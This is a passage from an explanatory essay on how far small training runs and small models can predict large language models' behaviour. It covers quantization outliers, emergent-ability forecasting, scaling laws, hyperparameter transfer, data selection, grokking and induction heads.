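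Dettmers and colleagues found such outliers in models of all sizes, but the share of layers affected rose from 65% to 100% between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters. Ordinary 8-bit methods began to fail at about the same size. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model, the outliers occupied only six positions in the internal vectors, but setting them to zero increased perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 600–1,000%.

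This change looks sudden when plotted against parameter count, but when Dettmers and colleagues plotted the same data against perplexity, it followed a smooth curve. They suggested that trends in smaller models might help predict such a change. The jump may also reflect differences other than size, because the only 6-billion-parameter model in the comparison was EleutherAI's GPT-J, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model came from Meta.

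Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues at the AI company Cohere tested the recipe directly in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023). They trained models of one architecture with different settings and measured how much accuracy each lost in 8-bit form. A 6-billion-parameter model lost 0.09% with strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, and 1.36% with weak weight decay. Models trained in fp16, a 16-bit format with a narrow range, also lost more accuracy than models trained in bf16, which covers a wider one. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter model with the best settings, and quantization changed its average accuracy by less than 0.3%, whereas Meta's OPT-66B had lost about 42% on three tests.

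The experiment shows that the training recipe strongly affects how much quantization damages a model. It is weaker evidence about the outliers themselves, because outliers as Dettmers and colleagues defined them did not predict which of the Cohere models would degrade. Ahmadian and colleagues also did not train a 52-billion-parameter model on poor settings, so their comparison at that size relies on OPT, which differed in other ways too.

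This case also shows what researchers on a small budget can miss. Ahmadian and colleagues began with models of 410 million parameters, but quantization did so little damage that they had to move up to 6 billion. By the compute rule, each run at 6 billion took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or ten days on four H100s, so a university group could have done the main experiment. It could not have done the final check, a run at 52 billion parameters that took more than a hundred times as many chip-hours.

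Later researchers have studied the outliers in much smaller models. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) finds them clearly at 160 million parameters. At 290 million parameters, normalising two quantities in the attention step reduced the main measure of outlier size from 28.3 to 6.8. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), Park and colleagues (2025) used a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers. That run would take four H100s about two months. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that Park and colleagues also changed the architecture, so the optimizer may not be the only cause.

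Researchers still disagree about why outliers form. *S2D* (2026) attributes their extreme size to the commonly used Adam optimizers. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that they help keep other activations at a useful size, and that removing them harms the model unless another mechanism does the same thing. Either way, a large model can avoid most of them. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter model with a modified architecture had few outliers and matched the loss of a standard one. That is slightly above the size at which Dettmers and colleagues had found outliers in every layer.

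### Predicting an ability before it appears

Some thresholds will still lie above the models that a group can use, and it would help to know roughly where. Snell and colleagues estimated this by fine-tuning. In the usual test, a model sees a few worked examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on more examples lets weaker models rise above chance, and the more examples they get, the further the threshold moves towards weaker models. Snell and colleagues described the shift with the formula

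E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where E is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. Setting D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

They fitted the formula to checkpoints of OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model from 2023 that scored at or near chance on four benchmarks. They then compared the predictions with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, which had passed the thresholds. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss. To find out how early the method worked, they repeated the fit without the later checkpoints. On MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, they could predict the threshold from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. On tests of grammar and common sense, they needed about half.

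A factor of four is small compared with the gap between universities and companies, or with the thousandfold range that OpenAI reported for numerical extrapolation, although extrapolation works only once an ability has begun to improve. But the fine-tuning method requires no pretraining, so a group can start from the largest public models its hardware can fine-tune. Snell and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 on hard programming problems, where even the 70-billion-parameter version solved almost nothing. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger model to check the prediction against.

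They don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may cause a change earlier than it would otherwise happen in training, or reveal an ability the model already has. Lu and colleagues (2024), as described in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). This makes the second explanation more plausible, because a model that is poor at in-context learning could fail a prompted test despite having much of the knowledge it needs.

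### Thresholds that fall over time

GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to do better than chance on MMLU. Du and colleagues note that by 2023, LLaMA-13B was outperforming GPT-3 with less compute. Before Zhao and colleagues partly reset it, Qwen2.5-0.5B also did better than chance on MMLU, with less than one three-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

Compute requirements have fallen much less than these parameter counts suggest, because recent small models are trained on far more text. Llama-3.2-1B has less than 1% of GPT-3's parameters but used about a sixth as much training compute. The threshold for the GPT-3 models is also uncertain. The next-largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the threshold could have been anywhere between 2.3 × 10²² and 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

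Better data is one reason for the fall. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text. The second rose above chance on MMLU and the common-sense test earlier, at a higher loss than the first, measured on the same sample of text. This is also a reason not to assume that a loss threshold such as 2.2 applies to every model.

Thresholds may also fall because developers tune their training data towards well-known benchmarks. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, raising the share of MMLU questions in the data from 5% to over 20% brought every 0.5-billion-parameter model up to chance level or better. A falling threshold on such a benchmark may therefore exaggerate how much cheaper the underlying ability has become to train.

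Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, predict that cheap models will approach the best ones in capability. The three MIT researchers argue that returns to extra compute diminish so strongly that even a company whose budget grows exponentially faster than others' will eventually have little advantage. A common form of scaling law shows how this could happen:

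L = L∞ + (C₀ / C)^α

L is the loss, C is the training compute, L∞ is a floor that no model can go below, and C₀ and α are constants. The second term is a model's distance from the floor, which shrinks as its training compute grows. Another model cannot beat its loss by more than this distance, however much compute it uses.

The convergence may be very slow, though. Suppose, for illustration, that α = 0.1 and a weaker model is 0.5 above the floor. A model trained with 10,000 times the compute is 0.2 above the floor, so the gap is 0.3. Once the weaker model is 0.1 above the floor, the same ratio of compute produces a gap of only 0.06. But reaching that point takes about ten million times the weaker model's original compute, or an equivalent improvement in algorithms.

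Gundlach and colleagues assume that models keep learning to predict the next token in a fixed distribution of text. The growing role of post-training and longer reasoning makes that assumption less safe. They also assume that differences in loss reflect differences in capability, and support this with benchmark data and theoretical models. Loss thresholds complicate this second assumption, because two models with almost the same loss can fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

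*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends the argument to the computing a model uses for each answer, and reports diminishing returns there too. They appear even on a measure with no upper limit, the time horizon, which the research organisation METR uses to track how long a task AI systems can complete. The paper also points out that benchmark accuracy must converge because it cannot exceed 100%. A cheap model that catches up on an old benchmark may therefore still lack abilities that the newest and largest models have just gained.

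## Predicting large training runs from small ones

Researchers may be able to predict a behaviour from small models even if it appears only in large ones, contrary to the sceptic's second premise. Companies already make such predictions before expensive training runs. A large model's loss is the easiest to forecast. It is harder to predict which training data will produce the better model, and hardest to predict scores on particular tests.

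### The scaling law for loss

A scaling law for pretraining usually has the form

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

- L is the loss on text the model has not seen.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss, written L∞ earlier. It is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A / N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters. The constant A sets its size, and a sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
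- B / D^b is the extra loss from having too few tokens, and B and b play the same roles.

Researchers train a range of small models, find the values of E, A, B, a and b that fit the results best, and use them to calculate L for a larger model.

The same formula indicates how to divide a budget. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, a larger model must train on fewer tokens for the same money. The loss is lowest where moving compute from one to the other no longer helps, which is the point at which

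a × A / N^a = b × B / D^b

The best N therefore grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D in proportion to C^(a/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, both grow as the square root of compute. With these choices of N and D, the loss above the floor is proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b)), which is the compute-only law that Gundlach and colleagues used, with α = ab/(a+b).

### Why two well-known studies disagreed

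Kaplan and colleagues published the first influential estimate of this trade-off in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Hoffmann and colleagues published a very different one in 2022, which researchers call "Chinchilla" after the model they trained. For a budget 1,000 times as large, the two studies recommend:

| | Best N grows as | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
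| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | 155 times as many | 6.5 times as many |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | C^0.50 | 32 times as many | 32 times as many |

Lourie and colleagues write that early language models were under-trained because their developers expected parameters to matter much more than data. GPT-3's published compute implies about 300 billion training tokens for 175 billion parameters, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. Researchers who follow Hoffmann and colleagues use about 20 tokens per parameter.

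Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace much of the disagreement to the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's count left out the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers and back, which make up most of a very small model but little of a large one. By the figures in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), this omits 93.5% of the parameters in a model with 5.2 million, but only 8.4% in one with 902 million. The larger model has 174 times as many parameters, yet by Kaplan's count it has about 2,500 times as many. Parameters therefore seemed to grow faster with compute than they did.

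Pearce and Song simulated the Hoffmann study using Kaplan's count and small models, and obtained exponents close to Kaplan's. They conclude that 0.50 is right. According to Lourie and colleagues, the other 2024 paper found two more causes: the length of the warm-up (the early phase in which the learning rate rises) and a failure to tune hyperparameters for each model size.

A sceptic can fairly cite this episode, since small experiments misled the developers of some of the most expensive models of their time. But the mistakes were in the method, and researchers found them without needing a frontier run. The largest model they list has 902 million parameters.

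### How far loss predictions reach

Small training runs can accurately predict the loss of much larger ones. König and colleagues cite Bi and colleagues, who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxy models that used one-thousandth of the compute.

*Predict before you train* (2026) describes a similar success with particle-physics models, using little compute. The researchers fitted a scaling law to 136 combinations of compute and model size, none above 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They then trained five larger models, with up to 113 times the compute of the largest fitted run. All five came within 1% of the predicted loss, with an average error of 0.26%. At the speed assumed earlier, four H100s would finish the largest fitted run in about half an hour and the largest test run in about two and a half days.

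Percentages like these make the predictions look somewhat better than they are, because the measured loss includes the irreducible part. If a model's loss is 2.0 and the irreducible part is 1.7, a 1% error is 0.02, which is about 7% of the 0.3 that better training could still remove.

Leaving the floor, E, out of the formula is a worse mistake. The power law then falls towards zero, so its predictions for large models are too low. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted such a formula to the smaller Pythia models, and it underestimated the loss at 12 billion parameters by 0.50 nats, the usual unit of loss. Adding a floor reduced the prediction error on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, from 22% to 6%. For a second set of Pythia models, trained on text without duplicates, the error fell only from 22% to 10%.

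### Hyperparameters for models too large to tune

A scaling law predicts what a well-tuned large model can achieve, but researchers still have to choose that model's hyperparameters. Maximal update parametrization, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets them tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one. Normally, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, that is, as each layer produces more numbers. Every number in the next layer is a weighted sum of all of these, and a training step shifts the weights in ways that reinforce one another, so doubling the width roughly doubles the step's effect. With the common Adam optimizer, the method compensates by dividing the learning rate of the inner layers by the width, and it also adjusts the starting parameters and the output layer. A step then changes each layer's output by about the same amount at any width,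 so a base learning rate that works at a width of 256 should also work at 4,096. Researchers can also fit a scaling law to the best learning rate itself. Lourie and colleagues write that many such methods work reasonably well, probably because imperfect settings do little harm to large models.

### Why small models look unreliable

Poor tuning hurts small models much more than large ones, which is why Lourie and colleagues blame it for the failures of small experiments. They cite a literature survey that found scaling laws unreliable when fitted to models with 100 million parameters or fewer.

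To test their explanation, they trained models of seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters, on educational web text, with 32 tokens per parameter. For each run they drew seven hyperparameters at random, including the batch size, the weight decay and a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.1. They tried between 826 and 934 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at each of the next two and 64 at the largest. They fitted the scaling law to the best results from models with 4 to 34 million parameters, used the next two sizes to check their choices, and kept the 268-million-parameter models for the final test.

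They then repeated the fit with fewer combinations to see how much tuning was necessary:

| Combinations per model size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate a law |
| 64 | A visible law, but imprecise predictions |
| 256 | An accurate law |

A scaling law describes the lowest loss that a model of a given size can reach. Poor tuning raises the loss by a different amount at each size, and with only a few tries, these errors hide the trend.

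At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. (Bits per character is the loss per character of text, so models that use different tokens can be compared.) Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of including at least one near-optimal combination at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger.

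Fewer hyperparameters matter as models grow, which also makes large models easier to tune. Near the best combination, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from it. If γ hyperparameters matter independently, the distance from the best combination to the closest of M random tries shrinks as M^(−1/γ), so the gap between their losses shrinks as M^(−2/γ). Halving that gap takes four times as many tries when γ is 4, but only 1.4 times as many when γ is 1. Lourie and colleagues estimate that γ falls to about 1 in their larger models.

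Thorough tuning is therefore most necessary for small models, which take the least compute to train. If the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. One run with 1 billion parameters then uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million. Lourie and colleagues report that a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one GPU, so a group with four GPUs could try 256 combinations of settings in less than three days.

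Other refinements helped but weren't essential. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduced the error on the test models by 98%, but a rough law was visible without it. Lourie and colleagues also counted parameters in six ways and found that each gave a reasonable law. This is compatible with Pearce and Song's explanation, which concerns how to divide a budget between parameters and data. A wrong count can distort that division even when the law predicts loss well.

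### The position of the normalisation layers

As a demonstration, Lourie and colleagues returned to the question of where to place the normalisation layers in a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. These layers rescale activations to keep them in a manageable range. The original 2017 design placed them after each block of computation (post-norm), and a 2018 paper moved them in front (pre-norm). An influential 2019 study favoured pre-norm in most settings but post-norm for translation between languages with plenty of data. A theoretical analysis settled the question in 2020 by showing that pre-norm makes the first training steps more stable.

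Lourie and colleagues trained 1,151 post-norm models and 384 pre-norm models with 4, 34 or 134 million parameters. By their calculation, this took about as much compute as four or five runs with 1 billion parameters. Post-norm was harder to tune at every size, and many of its runs ended at the same mediocre loss. Pre-norm reached a lower loss for the same compute over the range they tested, so the small experiments showed that pre-norm was better, a conclusion the field had taken nearly three years to reach.

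The researchers knew that answer in advance, however, and their extrapolations were inconclusive. The fitted laws predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm, at sizes beyond those tested, if each design could have its own irreducible loss, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if both had the same one. The researchers preferred pre-norm in part because it was easier to tune and in part because it did better at the sizes they tested.

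The same weakness limits long extrapolations in general. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The laws' predictions agreed near the data but diverged further out, because their estimates of E varied widely. Most of the improvement in small models comes from the terms that shrink with size, so E is hard to estimate from these runs. But E largely determines which design performs best in very large models, where those terms are small.

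The final test was also far from frontier scale. Training a model with 268 million parameters on 32 tokens per parameter takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the largest known training run used roughly 36 million times as much. The experiment supports the claim that well-tuned small models follow regular laws, and that these laws hold for somewhat larger models. It can't show that the better of two designs at small scale would still be better at frontier scale.

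### Failures between codebases

Results can also fail to carry over between models of the same size. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Fedus and colleagues at Google asked why so few of the many proposed improvements to the transformer had caught on. They rebuilt the proposals in one codebase and compared them with a standard 223-million-parameter model on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

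Most of the modifications did not meaningfully improve the model. Those that did were mainly small changes, changes that increased the parameter count or slowed the model down, and methods originally developed in the same codebase. Narang and colleagues suspect that improvements depend strongly on implementation details. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code for mistakes. Six replied, and all six confirmed that it was correct.

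Narang and colleagues kept either the parameter count or the number of operations roughly constant in most comparisons, so scale can't explain the failures, and the study isn't evidence that small-scale findings fail at larger scale. A company that tested ideas only on large models in its own codebase would risk the same problem. The study may also be biased against the modifications. Narang and colleagues kept the hyperparameters fixed because they wanted improvements that work without special tuning, so a modification that needed a different learning rate would have looked worse than it was.

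In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent repeated the exercise with newer proposals. They compared 19 modifications with an unmodified baseline at 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the baseline three times to measure how much the average score on 12 tests varies by chance. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only two modifications were reliably better than the baseline, by less than one percentage point, and five were reliably worse.

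They then tested some of the designs at 3 billion parameters. One of the two winners failed to train with any of its three random seeds. In every run that finished, whether a modification helped or hurt matched the result at 1.2 billion. But the smaller runs did not predict which modifications would help most. The improvements' ranks at the two sizes had a correlation of −0.27, although with differences this small, chance could account for much of the reordering.

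These results also challenge an assumption behind the method of Lourie and colleagues, who choose between designs by loss alone. They assume, based on earlier evidence, that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their architectures differ. If this is true, a researcher can look for the design with the lowest loss and ignore abilities that small models don't yet have. Lourie and colleagues checked this assumption for pre-norm and post-norm models on a few tests, and it held.

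The assumption that a lower loss means better test scores did not hold for every design that the Tencent researchers trained, although all of their 1.2-billion-parameter models were trained on the same data. One modification to the attention step raised the loss by 2.4% and lowered the average test score by 16 percentage points. A change to another part of the network raised the loss by 13% but lowered the score by only 6 points. A researcher who looked only at the loss would have ranked these two designs in the wrong order. The large mismatches occurred in modifications to attention, so the assumption may still be reasonable for other changes, but researchers need to test it each time.

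### Choosing training data

Lourie and colleagues do not claim that their method works for comparing datasets. Changing the data changes the relationship between loss and ability, so a lower loss no longer means a better model. This is a major limitation, because choosing the training data is one of the most important decisions in developing a model.

Researchers usually choose a training dataset by training one small model on each candidate and assuming that the winner would also win at full size. The Allen Institute for AI built *DataDecide* (2025) to measure how often this works. It contains models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 text datasets, along with each model's scores on 10 tests. Its measure of success is decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that the small models rank in the same order as the large ones. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs,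 and guessing would get half of them right.

How well small models can be used to predict which data will give the best results depends heavily on the test. The prediction takes little compute for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and ARC, a set of school science questions. It takes more for HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. On SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, the ranking of datasets is hard to predict from models of any size.

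In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used the same models to try to identify the useful tests in advance. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores on a test, divided by the average score. Noise is how much one model's score fluctuates over its last few checkpoints, also relative to the average. On ARC's harder questions, the score of a single 1-billion-parameter model varied by 1.7 percentage points over its last 30 checkpoints, so a smaller difference between two datasets could easily be due to when training stopped.

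The ratio of signal to noise was closely related to decision accuracy, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither signal nor noise was on its own. This suggests some inexpensive ways to make small experiments more reliable. Researchers can average a model's scores over several checkpoints, drop the noisiest parts of a test, or measure the probability the model gives to the right answer instead of counting correct answers. Heineman and colleagues found that all three helped. For some tests, a subset with fewer than half the questions was a better guide than the whole test.

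These remedies don't address a more basic problem with the comparisons. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers usually train every small model with the same hyperparameters to keep the comparison fair, whereas a company training its final model tunes them to the chosen dataset. Researchers should therefore ask which dataset gives the best result after tuning. *DataDecide* doesn't answer that question because it uses fixed hyperparameters.

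A small change in learning rate can reverse which dataset looks better. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on the DCLM dataset and on a version from which they had removed more of the repetition. At one ordinary learning rate, the original gave a lower loss and higher test scores. At a slightly higher rate, the less repetitive version did better on both measures.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. One training step with learning rate η changes the loss on the validation text (text held back for testing) by about

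−η × (alignment) + (η² / 2) × (curvature)

Alignment measures how much a step that improves predictions on the training text also improves them on the validation text. Curvature measures how quickly that benefit fades as the step gets longer. Both depend on the dataset. When the learning rate η is very small, the curvature term, which is proportional to η², is negligible, so the ranking of datasets depends on alignment. At ordinary learning rates, curvature also matters and can change which dataset ranks first.

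Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The resulting models are worse, but they give a more reliable ranking of the datasets. They tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the larger models separately for each one, which took more than 20,000 training runs in total. At ordinary learning rates, the rankings from three kinds of small model correlated below 0.75 with a larger model's ranking. At very low rates, the correlation rose above 0.92, and for one pairing, with a 1-billion-parameter target model, it exceeded 0.95.

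Lourie and colleagues give seemingly conflicting advice, to tune small models as thoroughly as possible, because they compare designs on fixed data, where the goal is to measure the best achievable loss. For datasets, Wang and colleagues would also accept full tuning of every candidate, and they offer the low learning rate as a substitute that takes less compute. But by their own explanation, training this way mostly measures how closely a dataset resembles the validation text, so if that text is a poor sample of what the final model needs, the ranking will be poor too. They also tested only training that uses each document once.

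Another option is to include the data in the scaling law itself. *InfoLaw* (2026) adds terms for the quality of the text and the number of times it repeats. Its predicted loss was always within 1% of the actual loss for mixtures and model sizes outside the fitted data, up to 7 billion parameters. Data questions are therefore more tractable than the limits reported by Lourie and colleagues suggest, at least when the goal is to predict loss.

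### Predicting test scores

Users usually care about what a model can do, but its score on a task is harder to predict than its loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published data on how task performance changes with pretraining loss. Performance closely followed a straight line in only 39% of cases, even after the usual mathematical transformation. In the rest, it could jump suddenly, get worse as loss fell, or show no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely.

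The 39% is a share of the cases researchers happened to study, so it isn't the probability that a new task will be predictable. It also covers only one simple kind of trend, and a curve that bends can still be predictable if someone knows its shape.

Part of the difficulty is the all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes smoother measures that can be calculated at every point in training. The paper applies one of them to early checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B to predict the model's score on ARC's harder questions after about 18 times as much training, with a typical error of about two percentage points. This is more useful to the owner of a large run than to a small group, because even the first eighteenth of that run would take four H100s more than three months. However, a small group could do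 the same study on Olmo 3's published checkpoints without training anything.

Reasoning is the hardest case because small models can barely do it. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) tracked a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, during training. The model's accuracy fell gradually as training continued, while that of much larger models trained on the same data rose steadily. Anyone relying on the small model's score would have concluded that more training was harmful.

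Their method, rBridge, measures how well a small model predicts a frontier model's written reasoning for each problem, rather than whether the small model can solve the problem itself. The researchers score the predictions token by token and give more weight to the tokens the frontier model was most confident about. The weighting is meant to emphasise the steps that matter and play down numbering, line breaks and turns of phrase. Even a small model that cannot produce a solution assigns some probability to one, and the resulting score improves smoothly with training.

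Koh and colleagues first used rBridge to rank the 25 *DataDecide* datasets. With proxy models of fewer than 100 million parameters, they reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% for a 1.2-billion-parameter target. Older measures needed at least 100 times as much compute to do equally well. MATH500 was too noisy even for the target model, so the experiment used only ARC and a test of common sense. It therefore doesn't show that rBridge can rank datasets for difficult mathematics.

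For harder tests, the researchers used 1-billion-parameter models to predict the performance of 13- and 32-billion-parameter models. Across six benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming, the predictions were off by an average of 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points, and rBridge did better overall than the six alternatives. The small and large models trained on the same text, and each data point compared them after the same number of tokens. This is an easier task than choosing between datasets, because two models that both improve with training will show a strong relationship almost automatically. The researchers also applied a relationship fitted on one dataset to a second dataset to predict a 7-billion-parameter model, and the error was low. They ran only one such test because training the two extra models took thousands of GPU-hours.

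All these studies mainly predict what a model can do right after pretraining, but users rarely see a model at that stage. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) examined whether the best pretraining data remains the best after supervised fine-tuning. They trained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, fine-tuned them on the same instructions, and compared their scores on 20 benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. The average correlation was 0.49 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.59 for models with 1 billion.

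Each of these correlations comes from only nine mixtures, so the figures for single benchmarks are rough, but the differences between subjects were large. Fine-tuning mostly preserved the mixtures' rankings on science and common-sense questions, but often changed them on tests of fine distinctions in meaning. On two benchmarks, the correlation for the smaller models was about −0.3, so mixtures that scored higher than the others after pretraining tended to score lower than the others after fine-tuning.

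## Mechanisms worked out in small models

Scaling laws predict how well a large model will perform, but not how it arrives at its answers. To study that, researchers often analyze a network small enough to understand completely. They might then make any of three claims about a mechanism they find: that it can occur in a neural network, that it does occur in large models, or that it explains what large models do. Experiments on a small network can establish only the first claim. The other two require tests on large models, but researchers don't have to train those models themselves.

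### A network that learns to add

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. Adding 50 to 100 gives 150, which is one full turn plus 37, so the answer is 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with about 226,000 parameters on this task. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers as training data and trained for 40,000 epochs (passes through that data).

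The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on unseen pairs. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

*Grokking on modular addition*, 575-lab's replication of this run, reports a training time of about 21 minutes on an L4, a modest data-centre GPU, or roughly three hours without a GPU. Even at the higher rental price of an H100, 21 minutes would cost about a dollar. By the compute rule, the run takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, some 800 billion times less than the largest known training run. The work mainly required the researchers' time, since Nanda and colleagues did much of the analysis by hand.

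They found that the network adds by trigonometry:

1. It places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w × a, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It adds the two angles using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). Full turns don't change an angle, so 150 and 37 land on the same spot.
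3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It adds up these scores over the five circles, and the answer with the highest total wins.

With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so its total falls well below the correct answer's.

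Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Performance fell to chance when they deleted the five frequencies. When they kept those and deleted nearly everything else, performance improved, with the loss falling by 70%.

They then used the same deletions to track the network during training. By epoch 1,400 it had memorised the training pairs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, its loss stayed flat on both training and unseen pairs, but deleting the five frequencies did more and more damage because the network was gradually switching to trigonometry for sums it had already memorised. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only after that, when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

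The sudden jump therefore had a gradual cause, which is relevant to the debate about emergent abilities. However, Nanda and colleagues could measure the gradual part only because they already knew the final procedure, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

Grokking also requires particular conditions. Networks that trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised immediately, and those that trained on 20% or less had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Without weight decay or some other pressure towards simpler solutions, the networks never grokked. Language models, by contrast, train on most of their text only about once, and *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) argues that researchers have to redefine grokking before they can look for it in these models.

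Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, proposed such a definition. They separated test sentences by whether their key phrase had appeared in a stretch of the training text, and found delayed generalisation for five grammatical phenomena. So something like grokking occurs in language models, though not necessarily for the same reason as in small networks. The delay is not fully understood even in small networks. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) still treats its length as an open question before proposing an answer. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, removed the delay by giving a network the input embeddings that a smaller, weaker one had learned.

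### The same procedure in language models

Small networks that solve the same task can differ in detail. When 575-lab repeated its run with identical settings, data and random seed, the network used four frequencies instead of five because of tiny rounding differences on the GPU. Other researchers found networks that combine the circles differently, using a procedure they named "Pizza" to distinguish it from the "Clock" procedure above. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one abstract algorithm. If anything carries over to language models, it is likely the general procedure, not the particular frequencies.

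*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B compute ordinary sums of two numbers below 100. All three models represent a number on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a straight line that tracks its size. The circle with period 10, for example, encodes the last digit. A circle stretched along a line forms a helix, and the models appear to turn the helices of the two numbers into the helix of their sum.

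Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this claim by giving GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing its internal representation of that number with the helix for the right one. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21. Inserting the model's real activations raised it by 8.34, and inserting a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions as the helix raised it by 6.13.

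This is good evidence that a mechanism from a network with 226,000 parameters also occurs in models about 30,000 times as large. It is weaker evidence that the mechanism explains how they do arithmetic. The interventions used only sums the model got right, and GPT-J got almost 20% wrong. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix recovered only 5.16 of 7.86 and did worse than the statistical summary. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied the same three models and concluded that they rely on a collection of heuristics in particular neurons, not on one algorithm. Both groups used public models, so more experiments like these could settle the disagreement without any pretraining.

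### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known mechanism that researchers have tried to follow from small models to large ones. An attention head is a unit that selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. If a text contains "Petra Novak" and "Petra" appears again later, an induction head raises the probability that "Novak" comes next. It depends on another head in an earlier layer, which has marked each token with the one before it. The induction head finds the token marked "Petra", which is "Novak", and copies it. This also works on random tokens that the model has never seen together, so it does not rely on memorised phrases.

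Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that these heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens, produce most in-context learning in models of any size. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They studied 34 transformers during training. In all those with more than one layer, this measure improved abruptly at the point when induction heads formed. They graded their own evidence as follows:

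| Claim | Small models with only attention layers | Small models with all the usual layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
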